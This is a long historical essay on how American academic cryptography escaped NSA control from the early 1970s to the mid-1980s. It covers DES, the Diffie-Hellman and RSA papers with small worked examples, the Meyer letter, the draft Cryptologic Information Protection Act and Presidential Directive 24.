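# Why academic cryptography escaped NSA control by the mid-1980s

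## What the NSA controlled, and what it lost by the mid-1980s

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own. From the early 1950s until about 1970, it also had a near-monopoly in the country on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to publish methods, some of which the agency regarded as secret. The NSA spent the next several years looking for ways to stop such papers, or at least see them before publication. By the mid-1980s, academic cryptography, meaning research done outside government secrecy, appeared in journals and at conferences without anyone's permission, but companies still needed a licence to sell encryption devices abroad. In its documents, the NSA calls the field "public cryptography",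 a term it also uses for commercial cipher equipment.

### Interception and protection

The agency's two tasks give it opposite interests in the spread of good ciphers. It can intercept foreign governments' messages more easily when they encrypt badly, but protecting American messages requires good ciphers, and foreigners can usually get any cipher that Americans can buy freely.

*A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a volume of classified lectures for newcomers to the NSA's protection side, explains why universities worried the agency. Boak expected that if first-class American mathematicians and engineers took up codebreaking, they would educate the countries whose traffic the NSA targeted, and those countries would then improve their ciphers. He thought it less likely, but possible, that an academic would publish a technique that put American systems at risk. He also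 warned colleagues against thinking only of the Soviet Union when deciding what to keep secret, because some categories of information would help other countries a great deal but be of little use to the Soviets, whose cryptography was already good.

The NSA's job of protecting communications was a reason to want more cryptography in private hands. A 1976 presidential directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012), ordered a plan for protecting private-sector microwave links, with the Defense Department and the NSA assisting. The agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of US government offices and defence firms. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a partly declassified internal NSA history, describes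 a split among officials over whether to help with a public cipher standard. Some feared that drug traffickers, terrorists and Third World governments would adopt it. Others held that securing one's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's. Expertise in protection stayed concentrated for decades. When Google found intruders in some Gmail accounts, it turned to the NSA, which *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2015) calls the only government agency with the necessary expertise.

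### A monopoly without a law behind it

Boak, an NSA lecturer, dates the agency's "near-monopoly" from the early 1950s to about 1970. Diffie and Hellman, two of the agency's best-known critics, also described a monopoly in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), the Stanford paper that set off much of the dispute. They ended the paper by complaining that the government's nearly total monopoly had discouraged outsiders from the field. Since both sides agree on this, it is probably true.

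No general law forbade private research on ciphers, so the reasons for the NSA's monopoly are less obvious. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had published the mathematical theory of secrecy by 1949, but few people followed him, seemingly for mainly practical reasons. The most advanced techniques were classified, so outsiders had to start without them, and hardly anyone outside government wanted cipher machines. According to Boak, commercial machines had existed for decades, but most came from overseas, notably Switzerland, and demand stayed small after the Second World War because many governments preferred to build their own. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in July 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that early on the only buyers apart from governments were drug dealers. Inman was speaking decades later and left out the oil companies that Boak mentions as customers,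 but both men describe a small market.

The NSA's remaining means of control was government research funding, and it was weak. Boak observed that the government paid for the vast majority of serious unclassified research in cryptography, through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The NSA could in principle have asked those bodies to stop paying, but he wrote that most of the officials who ran the grants came from universities and sympathised with academic freedom. Diffie and Hellman's paper acknowledges NSF support, and Johnson remarks, with some surprise, that no law prevented one part of the government from funding work that might break another part's monopoly.

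An arrangement like this lasts as long as outsiders have no reason to enter the field, and it gives the NSA very little leverage over anyone who enters anyway.

### Ciphers, keys and an exchange worked by hand

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The rule can be public as long as its result depends on a key, a piece of information that outsiders lack. In conventional cryptography the sender and receiver hold the same key, so somebody has to deliver it beforehand, for instance by courier or registered mail. Diffie and Hellman calculated that a network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs, each of which needs its own key. A thousand users would need 499,500 keys.

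Public-key cryptography removes the need for a courier to deliver secret keys. In one version, each user has a public key, which anybody can use to encipher a message to that user, and a secret key that deciphers it. The scheme is safe if nobody can feasibly compute the secret key from the public one. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 Stanford paper described such a system but gave no practical example. It did include a working method for two strangers to agree on a shared key while an eavesdropper hears every word. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT supplied a practical example of the two-key system, known as RSA.

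Two people, Alice and Bob, openly agree on a prime number p and a base g. Real systems need enormous primes, but p = 23 and g = 5 are enough to show how the method works. After every multiplication, they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder, written "mod 23".

Alice picks a secret number, 6, and computes 5⁶. Repeated squaring keeps the arithmetic small:

- 5² = 25, which leaves 2
- 5⁴ = 2² = 4
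- 5⁶ = 5⁴ × 5² = 4 × 2 = 8

She sends Bob the 8. Bob's secret is 15. He needs one more squaring, 5⁸ = 4² = 16, and then multiplies:

- 5¹⁵ = 5⁸ × 5⁴ × 5² × 5 = 16 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 640, which leaves 19

He sends Alice the 19. Each now raises the number that arrived to their own secret power:

- Alice: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2
- Bob: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Alice and Bob now both hold the number 2, which neither of them sent. They agree because Alice has computed (5¹⁵)⁶ and Bob (5⁶)¹⁵, and both equal 5⁹⁰. The eavesdropper has 23, 5, 8 and 19. The obvious way for her to get the key is to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and with numbers this small she succeeds on the sixth try. A much larger prime makes this search impractical. For a prime of 200 bits, or about 60 decimal digits, Diffie and Hellman estimated that an honest user would need at most 400 multiplications for each computation.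 The best method they knew for recovering a secret exponent would take an eavesdropper about 10³⁰ operations, though they had no proof that a faster method did not exist.

The exchange does not assure Alice that the 19 came from Bob. Diffie and Hellman suggested a protected public directory of everyone's values to deal with this, but in 1981 Boak still listed impersonation among several reasons the NSA was not ready to accept public-key methods as "a wave of the future".

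For the question of control, these doubts matter less than the length of the description. The secret was a good idea expressed in a few lines of school arithmetic. Rebuilding it takes no rare material or special machine, and customs officers have nothing to find. Parts of the work had also left the country before the journal printed the paper in November 1976, because the authors had presented them at a symposium in Ronneby, Sweden, that June. The NSA still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal agency history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes.

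### The legal tools

Several laws and orders allowed the government to restrict technical information, but it was hard to find one that applied to a professor who had no security clearance and had come up with an idea on his own.

| Tool | What it reaches | Difficulty with academic cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Classification under executive order | Secrets that the government produces or controls | Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material |
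| Atomic Energy Act (1946, replaced 1954) | Data on nuclear weapons and materials, secret from creation even when a private person produces them | Congress had passed nothing similar for ciphers |
| Patent secrecy order | An invention for which someone seeks a patent | An author can publish without applying for one |
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Exports of listed military items, including cipher equipment, and of related technical data | Unclear whether a paper or a talk counts as an export |

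The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also describes an older statute, passed between the world wars, against publishing information about diplomatic codes and ciphers. The statute helps a government protect codes already in use but has little bearing on a new theorem.

The NSA used one of these tools against an academic when it obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but the government later lifted the order. The ITAR looked more promising because its term "technical data" covers information about how to design, make or use a controlled item. The National Research Council explains that officials could treat a lecture inside the United States as a possible export if foreigners could attend. Under that reading, a mathematician would need a State Department licence before speaking. Lawyers call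 this a prior restraint because it restricts speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints.

In October 1977, shortly before he was due to present new work at Cornell University, Hellman asked Stanford's counsel, John Schwartz, whether the law prevented publication. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Schwartz concluded that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act appeared to do so. The government's only other likely weapon was the arms export law. Its regulations exempted information already published and publicly available, which did not help an author whose paper had yet to appear, but it was unclear whether a prosecution would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Schwartz, as the university's lawyer, was hardly neutral, but the Justice Department's own lawyers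 also came to doubt the licensing theory from 1978 onwards, and Boak told his NSA audience in a classified lecture that the government's leverage was "rather limited".

### What counts as escape

Academics won only a limited victory over the NSA. By the mid-1980s an American academic could do research on ciphers and publish it without a licence. A voluntary prepublication review, begun in 1980, let authors send papers to the NSA for comment but left them free to refuse. The National Research Council saw no lasting chill on research and found that the agency had asked for only a few changes.

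"Escape" refers to that freedom to publish and to nothing wider. The government kept three things:

- Product exports. Cipher equipment stayed on the State Department's munitions list, and a manufacturer needed a licence to ship it.
- Federal standards. The NSA had influenced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher with a 56-bit key that the government published in 1977 for unclassified use. In 1984 a presidential directive made the NSA's director responsible for reviewing and approving security standards for government information systems.
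- Part of research funding. The NSA had begun to pay for academic cryptography, and Inman had secured a promise that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants in the field with the agency. The NSF went on making its own awards.

The NSA's domestic control seems to have outlasted the Cornell symposium of October 1977, where Hellman gave his talk and nothing happened to him. Corrigan-Gibbs dates the end of that control to the symposium, but nobody in the room could be sure that a prosecution would not follow, and the NSA afterwards drafted a bill that would have let a board restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. The talk showed that researchers would take the risk, which remained for some years.

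Losing control of publication did not necessarily mean losing the ability to read foreign traffic. Inman recalled that foreign users adopted the new methods far more slowly than he had feared, so less traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected.

### Explanations and tests

Historians and participants have offered various reasons for this outcome. Five deserve a proper test:

- Business demand: banks and other firms needed ciphers for commercial data, which gave open research a lawful purpose and a market.
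- Constitutional doubt: Justice Department lawyers thought that a licence requirement for publication would probably fail under the First Amendment, so the NSA could not safely carry out its strongest threat.
- Press coverage: reporters exposed pressure on researchers and made further pressure politically expensive.
- Research abroad: cryptographers in other countries were publishing too, so silence in the United States would have protected little.
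- Export controls: the NSA could limit the spread of usable products at the border and therefore had less need to fight over papers.

Two rival accounts, if correct, would make these factors less important. One is that control came too late, because the central ideas were in print before the agency had settled on a way to stop them. The other is that the government was divided. The NSF, the Commerce Department and influential members of Congress had different goals from the NSA, and no one overruled them on its behalf.

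Timing is the easiest test of a proposed cause, since one that appeared only after the NSA had abandoned an attempt at control cannot explain why the attempt failed. The agency's own records help establish motive because they show which obstacles worried officials when they were not addressing the public. These records require some caution because Johnson relied heavily on interviews with Inman, who had a reputation to protect, and Boak was a participant as well as a lecturer, having gone to the NSF in April 1977 to discuss its cryptography grants.

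It also helps to ask what each cause could have prevented. Hostile newspaper coverage can help defeat a bill in Congress, but it has no effect on a journal already in foreign libraries. Export licensing can stop a machine from leaving the country without restricting the theory behind it. Finally, it helps to compare cryptography with a field that stayed secret. Nuclear weapons design is the obvious choice because the law applied to private scientists from 1946, decades before the NSA had to write to professors.

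## 1971–1977: Bank demand, the Data Encryption Standard and the first open publications

Banks were the first private customers to need modern ciphers in any quantity, because they wanted to use cash machines. According to Johnson, Lloyds Bank of London asked IBM in 1971 about securing transactions from a cash-dispensing terminal. Horst Feistel, a German-born physicist at IBM's research centre, had already developed a suitable line of ciphers, called Lucifer, that nobody had an immediate use for. He sent it to Lloyds.

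Konheim, who became Feistel's manager at IBM in 1971, gives an earlier date in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*. He says IBM began work on the terminal in 1966, under a contract with Lloyds. The bank may have ordered the machine first and worried about the security of the line to it later. Feistel's interest in cryptography predated the bank's order. He had worked on military identification and cipher problems since the 1940s, joined IBM in 1968 and wanted to protect the privacy of computer files. Konheim thinks Feistel's research might have found no commercial application without the terminal.

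### A cipher for cash machines

A customer at the terminal inserted a card carrying an account number and typed a personal identification number. The bank's computer checked that the two matched and sent back a command to pay. IBM's engineers first considered the Hill cipher, which multiplies a message by a secret table of numbers. Walter Tuchman, who managed the project, saw that anyone who obtained enough messages along with their enciphered versions could recover the table by solving linear equations.

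Lucifer avoids this. It takes a fixed-length block of bits, swaps small groups of bits for others, shuffles the result and repeats the process many times under the control of the key. Shannon had recommended building ciphers from repeated simple operations in his 1949 paper on secrecy, and Feistel pointed to that paper when Tuchman asked where the idea for Lucifer came from. That answer may be incomplete, since Feistel had also worked alongside mathematicians who knew classified methods.

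According to IBM, the version in the Lloyds terminal varied the "Dispense cash" command, presumably so that a thief who recorded one could not play it back. The first terminal went into service in Essex in 1972. By September 1974 Lloyds had almost 500 and was planning more for shops and offices, according to a Computer Weekly story reproduced in Aldous's *Fifty Years Ago .... from the pages of Computer Weekly*.

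The government tried only once to keep Lucifer secret, and it acted late. IBM applied for an American patent on 30 June 1971. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an applicant may file abroad if six months pass without a secrecy order. The government did not issue an order on Feistel's patent until 17 October 1973, after Feistel had described his ideas in *Scientific American* that May. It lifted the order four weeks later.

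Konheim calls the order ludicrous, because Feistel "had let the cat out of the bag". But Victor Siber, then an IBM patent lawyer, told him that its arrival led the company to withdraw its European patent applications. Siber also suspected that the government wanted the order as a bargaining chip. That is plausible, because Washington was by then looking for a cipher of its own to publish.

### The bureau's call and the NSA's dilemma

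The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had authority under a 1965 law to set standards for federal computers. Ruth Davis of the NBS began looking into encryption in 1968 and concluded that the whole government needed a single standard. She asked the NSA for help. The two agencies agreed that the NBS would invite proposals from industry and the NSA would evaluate them. If none were suitable, the NSA would design a cipher itself.

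The invitation appeared in the *Federal Register* on 15 May 1973. It required a high level of security, a complete specification and availability to all users, so any winning design would have to be public. Leech and Chinworth (2001), in *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program*, describe the market at that point as "just emerging and fragmented", with incompatible products that discouraged buyers. The NBS received no acceptable submissions in the first round and repeated its call on 27 August 1974. Meanwhile, the NSA worked on its own design until Howard Rosenblum, its deputy director for research and engineering, found out that Tuchman was adapting Lucifer for general use. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the cipher.

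Some NSA officials opposed helping because they feared it would protect the agency's own targets, but American telephone calls were easy to intercept. Landau explains that by the 1970s, 70 per cent of AT&T's communications travelled by microwave radio. Microwave beams spread out, so an eavesdropper needs only a receiver nearby. The Soviet embassy was two blocks from the White House, and a Soviet country house at Glen Cove on Long Island was close to the microwave towers of the eastern seaboard. The KGB's targets included General Electric, Grumman and IBM. During the decade, the NSA told IBM that Soviet agents were systematically listening to its executives on the company's private microwave network.

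These interceptions strengthened the position of officials who put protection first, as the agency veteran Frank Rowlett had done since the Second World War. Johnson reports that once the agency had chosen to take part, officials turned to discussing how to limit the damage. A single influential standard appealed to them partly because it might drive competing ciphers out of the market and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about. They also wondered whether a cipher could be strong enough to defeat every shortcut yet still be breakable with very sophisticated and expensive equipment.

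### What eight bits are worth

If there is no faster way to break a cipher, an attacker has to try every key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the company's cipher against every attack except this exhaustive search. The agency also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

The table shows what that did, for an imaginary machine that tests a trillion keys a second.

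| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Compared with 56 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 213 days | 256 times harder |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 20 hours | – |
| 48 bits | 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | under 5 minutes | 256 times easier |

An attacker who tries every possible key finds the right one, on average, halfway through. The NSA's original request would have made this search 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times easier than IBM's design did. The compromise made it 256 times easier than IBM's design and 256 times harder than the NSA had requested.

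At an NBS conference in August 1976, leading academics argued that an attacker could break the 56-bit cipher with resources on the order of $9 million. Its defenders thought it safe against virtually any attack then feasible. If the critics were right and cost rises in proportion to the number of keys, an equally fast attack would have cost about $35,000 for a 48-bit key, which a rival company could have afforded, and about $2.3 billion for a 64-bit key. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was cryptography that would keep companies' secrets from competitors but not from a country making a dedicated effort. On these figures, a 56-bit key roughly met that aim, and a 48-bit key would not have.

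Tuchman gave a different account of how the key got shorter. He told Konheim by email that the limits of the chip design had set the key size, and that the NSA really cared about keeping the design criteria secret. Both accounts could be true, since a chip constraint would have made the agency's request easier to accept. But Johnson's history was written internally for readers with clearances, and its admission that the NSA pushed for a shorter key is against the agency's interest. That admission is also hard to reconcile with Inman's claim in a 1979 speech that the charge of tampering to weaken the cipher was "totally false".

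Some critics, including the historian David Kahn, suspected that the cipher had a hidden "trap door" that would let the NSA read everything. A Senate committee investigated the allegations in 1977 and cleared the agency. This satisfied few academics, but later technical evidence supported the agency. Research published in the early 1990s showed that the designers had protected the cipher against an attack that IBM and the NSA knew about by 1975 and nobody had yet published. The NSA had strengthened the cipher's internal design but had also shortened its key.

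The NBS adopted the finished cipher, DES, on 23 November 1976 and published it on 15 January 1977. It took effect in July. IBM licensed anyone to make or sell equipment using it in the United States, royalty-free. University researchers had seen the design in 1975, when the NBS asked for comments, and objected to its key. They now had a complete modern cipher to study, endorsed by the government.

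### Public keys in print

Diffie and Hellman's paper on public-key cryptography appeared in a journal in the same month that the NBS adopted DES. The paper did not include a practical two-key cipher, but Rivest, Shamir and Adleman at MIT devised one within a few months. Their cipher, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard.

In a small example, Bob picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. He subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. He then needs two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. He can use 3 and 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. He publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.

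- Alice wants to send the number 4. She computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
- Bob computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can repeat Bob's calculation and find the 7. But nobody knew a practical way to factor the product of two primes of about a hundred digits each. Unlike the key exchange in the 1976 paper, RSA lets Alice encipher a message without waiting for Bob to reply.

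Rivest's work had federal funding from the NSF and the Office of Naval Research, and the NSA had reviewed his NSF application beforehand. Johnson writes that the wording was so general "that the Agency did not spot the threat", and reviewers returned it without comment. They would have had reason to object, because people in the secret cryptologic world already knew the technique and still regarded it as classified. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had written about the two-key idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks followed with a paper in November 1973.

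The missed grant probably made little difference to the NSA's loss of control. The agency could advise the NSF only on the technical merits of a proposal. When Boak and a colleague asked for a larger role in April 1977, John Pasta, the NSF official responsible, refused to let the NSA control future grants. A rejection would also have deprived Rivest of money but not of essential equipment, since the discovery was mathematical. The problem was public by then, and Cocks had already solved it in one country before three people at MIT solved it in another, so others would very likely have solved it too.

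RSA spread quickly. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope to MIT. Corrigan-Gibbs, citing Steven Levy's book *Crypto*, says they received 7,000 requests.

These dates support the view that control came too late, because each time the NSA acted, foreigners could already read the idea in a library. The secrecy order on Lucifer came five months after Feistel's article. The visit to the NSF came five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper was published, and an NSA employee's letter warning the journal's publisher about export law came eight months after it. Inman obtained his promise from the Office of Naval Research after RSA was public.

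The NSA's lateness explains why it could not recover these three founding ideas, but not why it failed to get control of the ones that followed. A government can still restrict later papers in a field after the first ones are published. Physicists had published the discovery of nuclear fission by 1939, and Congress still imposed secrecy on weapons data in 1946, with lasting effect. Cryptographers had plenty left to discover in 1977, including better attacks, and the NSA kept looking for ways to restrict their papers.

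### Demand that existed and demand that researchers predicted

Business demand may help explain why academic cryptography escaped NSA control. Hellman cited this demand in the memo he sent Stanford's lawyer in 1977, before his talk at Cornell. He accepted that government secrecy about ciphers had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but wrote that there was "a commercial need today that did not exist in the 1940's". Businesses were processing more and more information by machine, which he thought created an economic danger, a threat to privacy and a remote possibility of police-state surveillance. He therefore considered weak commercial cryptography a national security problem in its own right.

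Hellman was asking a lawyer for protection, so he had reason to stress the public benefit. His motives were also more mixed than the memo suggests. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego and stopped asking what was right. But the commercial argument predated the memo. The 1976 paper had listed remote cash dispensers among the uses for cheap, strong ciphers, which links the Stanford work fairly directly to Lloyds Bank's demand for encryption.

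The British episode also supports him. According to Konheim, neither Ellis nor Cocks realised the commercial potential of their discovery, whereas Diffie and Hellman started from that potential. The British papers stayed classified until 1997. Evidently the discovery could be made without commercial need, but that need gave outsiders a reason to pursue it and to tell people when they succeeded.

Lloyds had hundreds of enciphering terminals three years before Inman became NSA director, and several firms later made DES chips at a profit, with banks as their main customers. Inman was therefore wrong about the market as a whole when he said in 2014 that high-grade systems became available but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them: "You had a supply but no demand for it." He was explaining why less foreign traffic became unreadable than the NSA had feared, and he was well placed to know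 about that. The NSA had already worked on DES with IBM for years by the time he toured California in 1977, puzzled about why young academics cared about ciphers.

The disagreement shrinks once demand is separated by date and product. In the early 1970s banks wanted to authenticate customers and protect commands to cash machines, and federal agencies wanted to protect unclassified data. DES, a conventional cipher, was enough for these buyers because a bank could install the keys in its own terminals. Public-key methods were for strangers, who did almost no business by computer in 1977. When the researchers told Inman that a new world was emerging in which people were going to need cryptography, they were making a forecast. It proved correct, but slowly. Landau notes that Google did not encrypt Gmail by default until 2010 and that few customers had asked for strong security. The 7,000 letters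 to MIT show curiosity about an idea, but most of the writers were very unlikely to be looking for a cipher machine to buy.

Even the demand for DES was partly the government's creation. Leech and Chinworth estimated that if industry had needed three to six more years to agree on its own standard, banks would have missed net savings from electronic transactions of between $215 million and $603 million in 1973 dollars. These figures are uncertain because NIST commissioned the study of its own programme, attempts to survey manufacturers failed, and the savings were inferred from data on banks' operating costs. The figures also cover only 1977 to 1982. A market that grew after July 1977 may have made DES hard to withdraw, and banks refused to replace it in 1987, but that market cannot explain why the NSA failed to stop papers that had already been published.

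Commercial demand may not have protected academic papers at all. If it had restrained the government, products should have escaped control first, since they were what customers paid for. But the firms with the most to gain from ciphers remained under licence. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes academics in the 1980s as free to publish and mostly content, while companies complained that export restrictions gave them little incentive to develop strong encryption.

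IBM's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Its customers, its patents and its interest in seeing its cipher become the federal standard gave it reasons to cooperate with the NSA. On the advice of the physicist Richard Garwin, it did decline to make its researchers submit papers for review before publication. But it kept quiet about the attack that had shaped the design of DES. One of its researchers, Don Coppersmith, described the attack in print almost twenty years later, after academics had rediscovered it.

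## 1977–1981: Press coverage, Congress and the NSA's failed search for a law

Business demand gave outsiders a reason to study ciphers but did little to protect those who published papers about them. Newspapers may have protected them more. From 1977 reporters followed the NSA's attempts to restrict academic cryptography, most of which failed. Hellman thought the coverage had helped. He recalled in a 2004 interview, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, that "the press was all on our side" on the freedom to publish.

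Sympathetic press coverage could have caused the NSA's retreat only by changing someone's decision, such as a researcher's about whether to speak or a congressman's about whether to support a bill. Dates help in judging its effect, because the White House had begun to move against the NSA's control of cryptography before newspapers took much interest in the subject.

### Distrust left over from Watergate

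Johnson blames much of the NSA's trouble with academics on bad timing. Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974. Five months later the journalist Seymour Hersh exposed CIA operations, and committees in both houses of Congress then examined the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The Senate's Church Committee reached some conclusions that favoured the agency, but Johnson complains that the public missed these and remembered only the sensational allegations of the journalist Tad Szulc and the former cryptologist Winslow Peck.

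That is only partly fair, because the NSA had done things that justified suspicion. In the 1960s and early 1970s it ran Minaret, an eavesdropping programme based on a domestic watch list. *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (National Security Archive, 2008) highlights a passage in which Johnson himself writes that the officials in charge disguised where their reports came from and seemed to understand that the operation was "disreputable if not outright illegal".

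People were therefore ready to believe that the NSA was interfering with private citizens before anyone had checked. The new administration was too. Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 with what Johnson calls a mandate to clean out the intelligence closet, and his vice president, Walter Mondale, had spent years overseeing the agencies as a senator. Johnson thought that anything that made the NSA appear to be inspecting Americans' private communications was bound to be badly received.

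### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper and was organising the Cornell symposium. He wrote as a member of the institute and gave only his home address. He pointed out that the ITAR covered technical articles on encryption and that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution for publishing them. He named no authors but listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. He ended by warning that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect".

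An IEEE official, E. K. Gannett, circulated the letter to members without comment, and copies reached reporters. Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata of *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. According to Johnson, Shapley thought the use of plain paper was deliberate, since it let the agency pass its view to academics and deny having done so.

Most of the evidence suggests that Meyer acted on his own. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence opened an inquiry late in 1977 and interviewed scientists as well as officials. *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the committee's public summary, concludes that Meyer acted alone and that no NSA official prompted him. Johnson, writing for readers with clearances, also says that Meyer "took matters into his own hands". But he adds, as the summary does not, that Meyer had already been pushing inside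 the agency for the use of the ITAR against publication. Although his threat was unauthorised, officials were already considering that approach along with other ideas.

Three days before the symposium, Schwartz, the Stanford lawyer, said he thought publication was legal. He promised that the university would defend Hellman in court, but said that if Hellman lost, it could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, wanted to present their own papers, but Schwartz advised against it. Stanford would find it harder to justify paying legal bills for students, who were not employees, and a long case would do more harm to someone without a permanent post. After speaking to their families, the students stood on the stage while Hellman gave the talk.

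Browne (1977) wrote the New York Times story the week after the symposium, too late to have influenced that decision. The scientific press had been reporting the quarrel for months, but Hellman relied on a lawyer's opinion and on his tenure. Browne reported that the letter dampened the mood of the meeting and deterred several postdoctoral students, whose positions were less secure, from presenting their papers. Hellman told him that a student would not enjoy job hunting "with three years of litigation hanging over your head".

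Browne also reported that the IEEE's lawyers considered publication lawful and that Commerce Department officials agreed. Commerce's opinion had limited authority, because the State Department issued licences under the ITAR. Still, the threat worked best on people who had not consulted anyone. An informant at the NSF told Browne that many such threats had no legal basis but that scientists "are not lawyers, and they don't know where they stand".

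This informant said that Meyer's letter was one of several NSA employees had sent and, more seriously, that people at the agency had told him privately they could get offending scientists' grants cut off. The Senate committee found no harassment, direct or indirect, and no NSA pressure on the NSF to refuse grants. It did find that some NSA officials had expressed concern about particular grants and asked to help review them. The two accounts may describe the same conversations, which an official responsible for grants could easily have taken as threats. The committee had better access to both sides than Browne did, but it relied on interviews with people who had good reason to put things mildly.

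The committee mainly criticized the law, concluding that vague federal rules "create an uncertainty which in itself is not conducive to creative scholarly work". It recommended that Congress clarify the government's role in public cryptography and that the NSF and the NSA discuss giving the NSA a part in peer review. The inquiry had grown partly out of hostile press stories, but its outcome was mild and gave the NSA an opening to ask Congress for a law.

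### Silence, a law or persuasion

Bobby Inman became the NSA's director at almost the same time that Meyer mailed his letter. He later described what followed as "a huge media uproar". That autumn and winter he had the agency's scientific advisory board and a committee of senior officials study the problem. The committee gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or seek voluntary cooperation from companies and academics.

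G Group, on the NSA's interception side, favored doing nothing. Its argument concerned the buyers of cipher machines more than the papers. A small country might rely on a weak machine that it believed was strong. Its officials would never read a journal of information theory, but they might read that Washington wanted to ban articles about codes. They could then begin to doubt their own machine and buy a better one, and the NSA would lose access to their traffic. G Group thought this danger was greatest in the Third World.

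The argument fitted the NSA's old habit of secrecy. People joked that the agency's initials stood for "Never Say Anything". According to *No Such Agency*, an NSA article, most senior officials thought for decades that public discussion of cryptology only made target nations more careful.

In August 1977, *Scientific American* described RSA to a general readership. Meyer's letter then produced the kind of publicity that G Group feared, including a senior intelligence official's remark to Browne that the Stanford and MIT work could give foreign powers military communications that were almost impossible to penetrate. The panel told Inman that the damage was already serious enough to require action. News coverage had made silence less useful, although the researchers had already done much to make it so by finding readers themselves.

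Nearly everything known about this internal debate comes from "NSA Comes Out of the Closet", an article in the agency's classified journal, *Cryptologic Quarterly*. Johnson's notes rely heavily on the article, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. *Clarification* (Patti, 2021) dates the article to spring 1996, correcting a claim that it was written around 1983. The agency declassified it but withheld the author's name, according to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in LWN's *Security quote of the week* (2021).

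### The draft Act

Inman first sought a law. Daniel Silver, the NSA's chief lawyer, circulated a draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have created a US Cryptologic Board with power to restrict the circulation of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Anyone who disobeyed could have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Hellman remembered the plan as similar to the Atomic Energy Act. Like that law, it would have applied to private individuals who had never held a clearance. But cryptologic material would have become secret only if a board restricted it, and the restriction would have expired.

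One of the NSA's main worries was that published theory would shorten the working lives of its older cipher machines. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some American machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. A five-year delay in publication would have done little to protect such machines, since it covered only about a tenth of their working lives. It would have been more useful against foreign governments choosing new equipment, because they would have had to choose without the latest American ideas.

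Johnson calls the draft "basically dead on arrival" and finds no evidence that anyone seriously considered it. In his account, Congress and the White House both wanted to free American business from trade restrictions imposed by the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Carter's staff also wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over most things, particularly where individual rights or academic freedom were involved. Press coverage plays little part in Johnson's explanation. Inman himself doubted that Congress would act.

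Hellman argued that the First Amendment would make it hard to stop researchers from speaking about their work. If they could not publish, he said, "they'll give 100 talks before they submit it for publication". In 1978, Justice Department lawyers began to doubt that the existing licensing rules could lawfully apply to publication, and a new statute aimed at the same papers would have faced a similar challenge.

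### The Commerce Department's rival claim

In November 1977, while senior NSA officials were recommending tighter control over cryptography, Carter signed Presidential Directive 24 (PD-24), which took part of that control away from them. The directive divided cryptography by the kind of information it protected. The NSA kept "national security cryptography", for information relating to national defence, whether classified or not. The Commerce Department got "national interest" cryptography, for unclassified information that deserved protection for other reasons, such as data on international currency exchange. A new Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), would deal with the public.

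The review behind PD-24 began soon after Carter took office, months before Meyer wrote to the IEEE. Officials considered, among other things, whether an intelligence agency should be in charge of protecting citizens' privacy so soon after Watergate. The stories about Meyer cannot have started the review, though they may have encouraged the officials who were finishing it.

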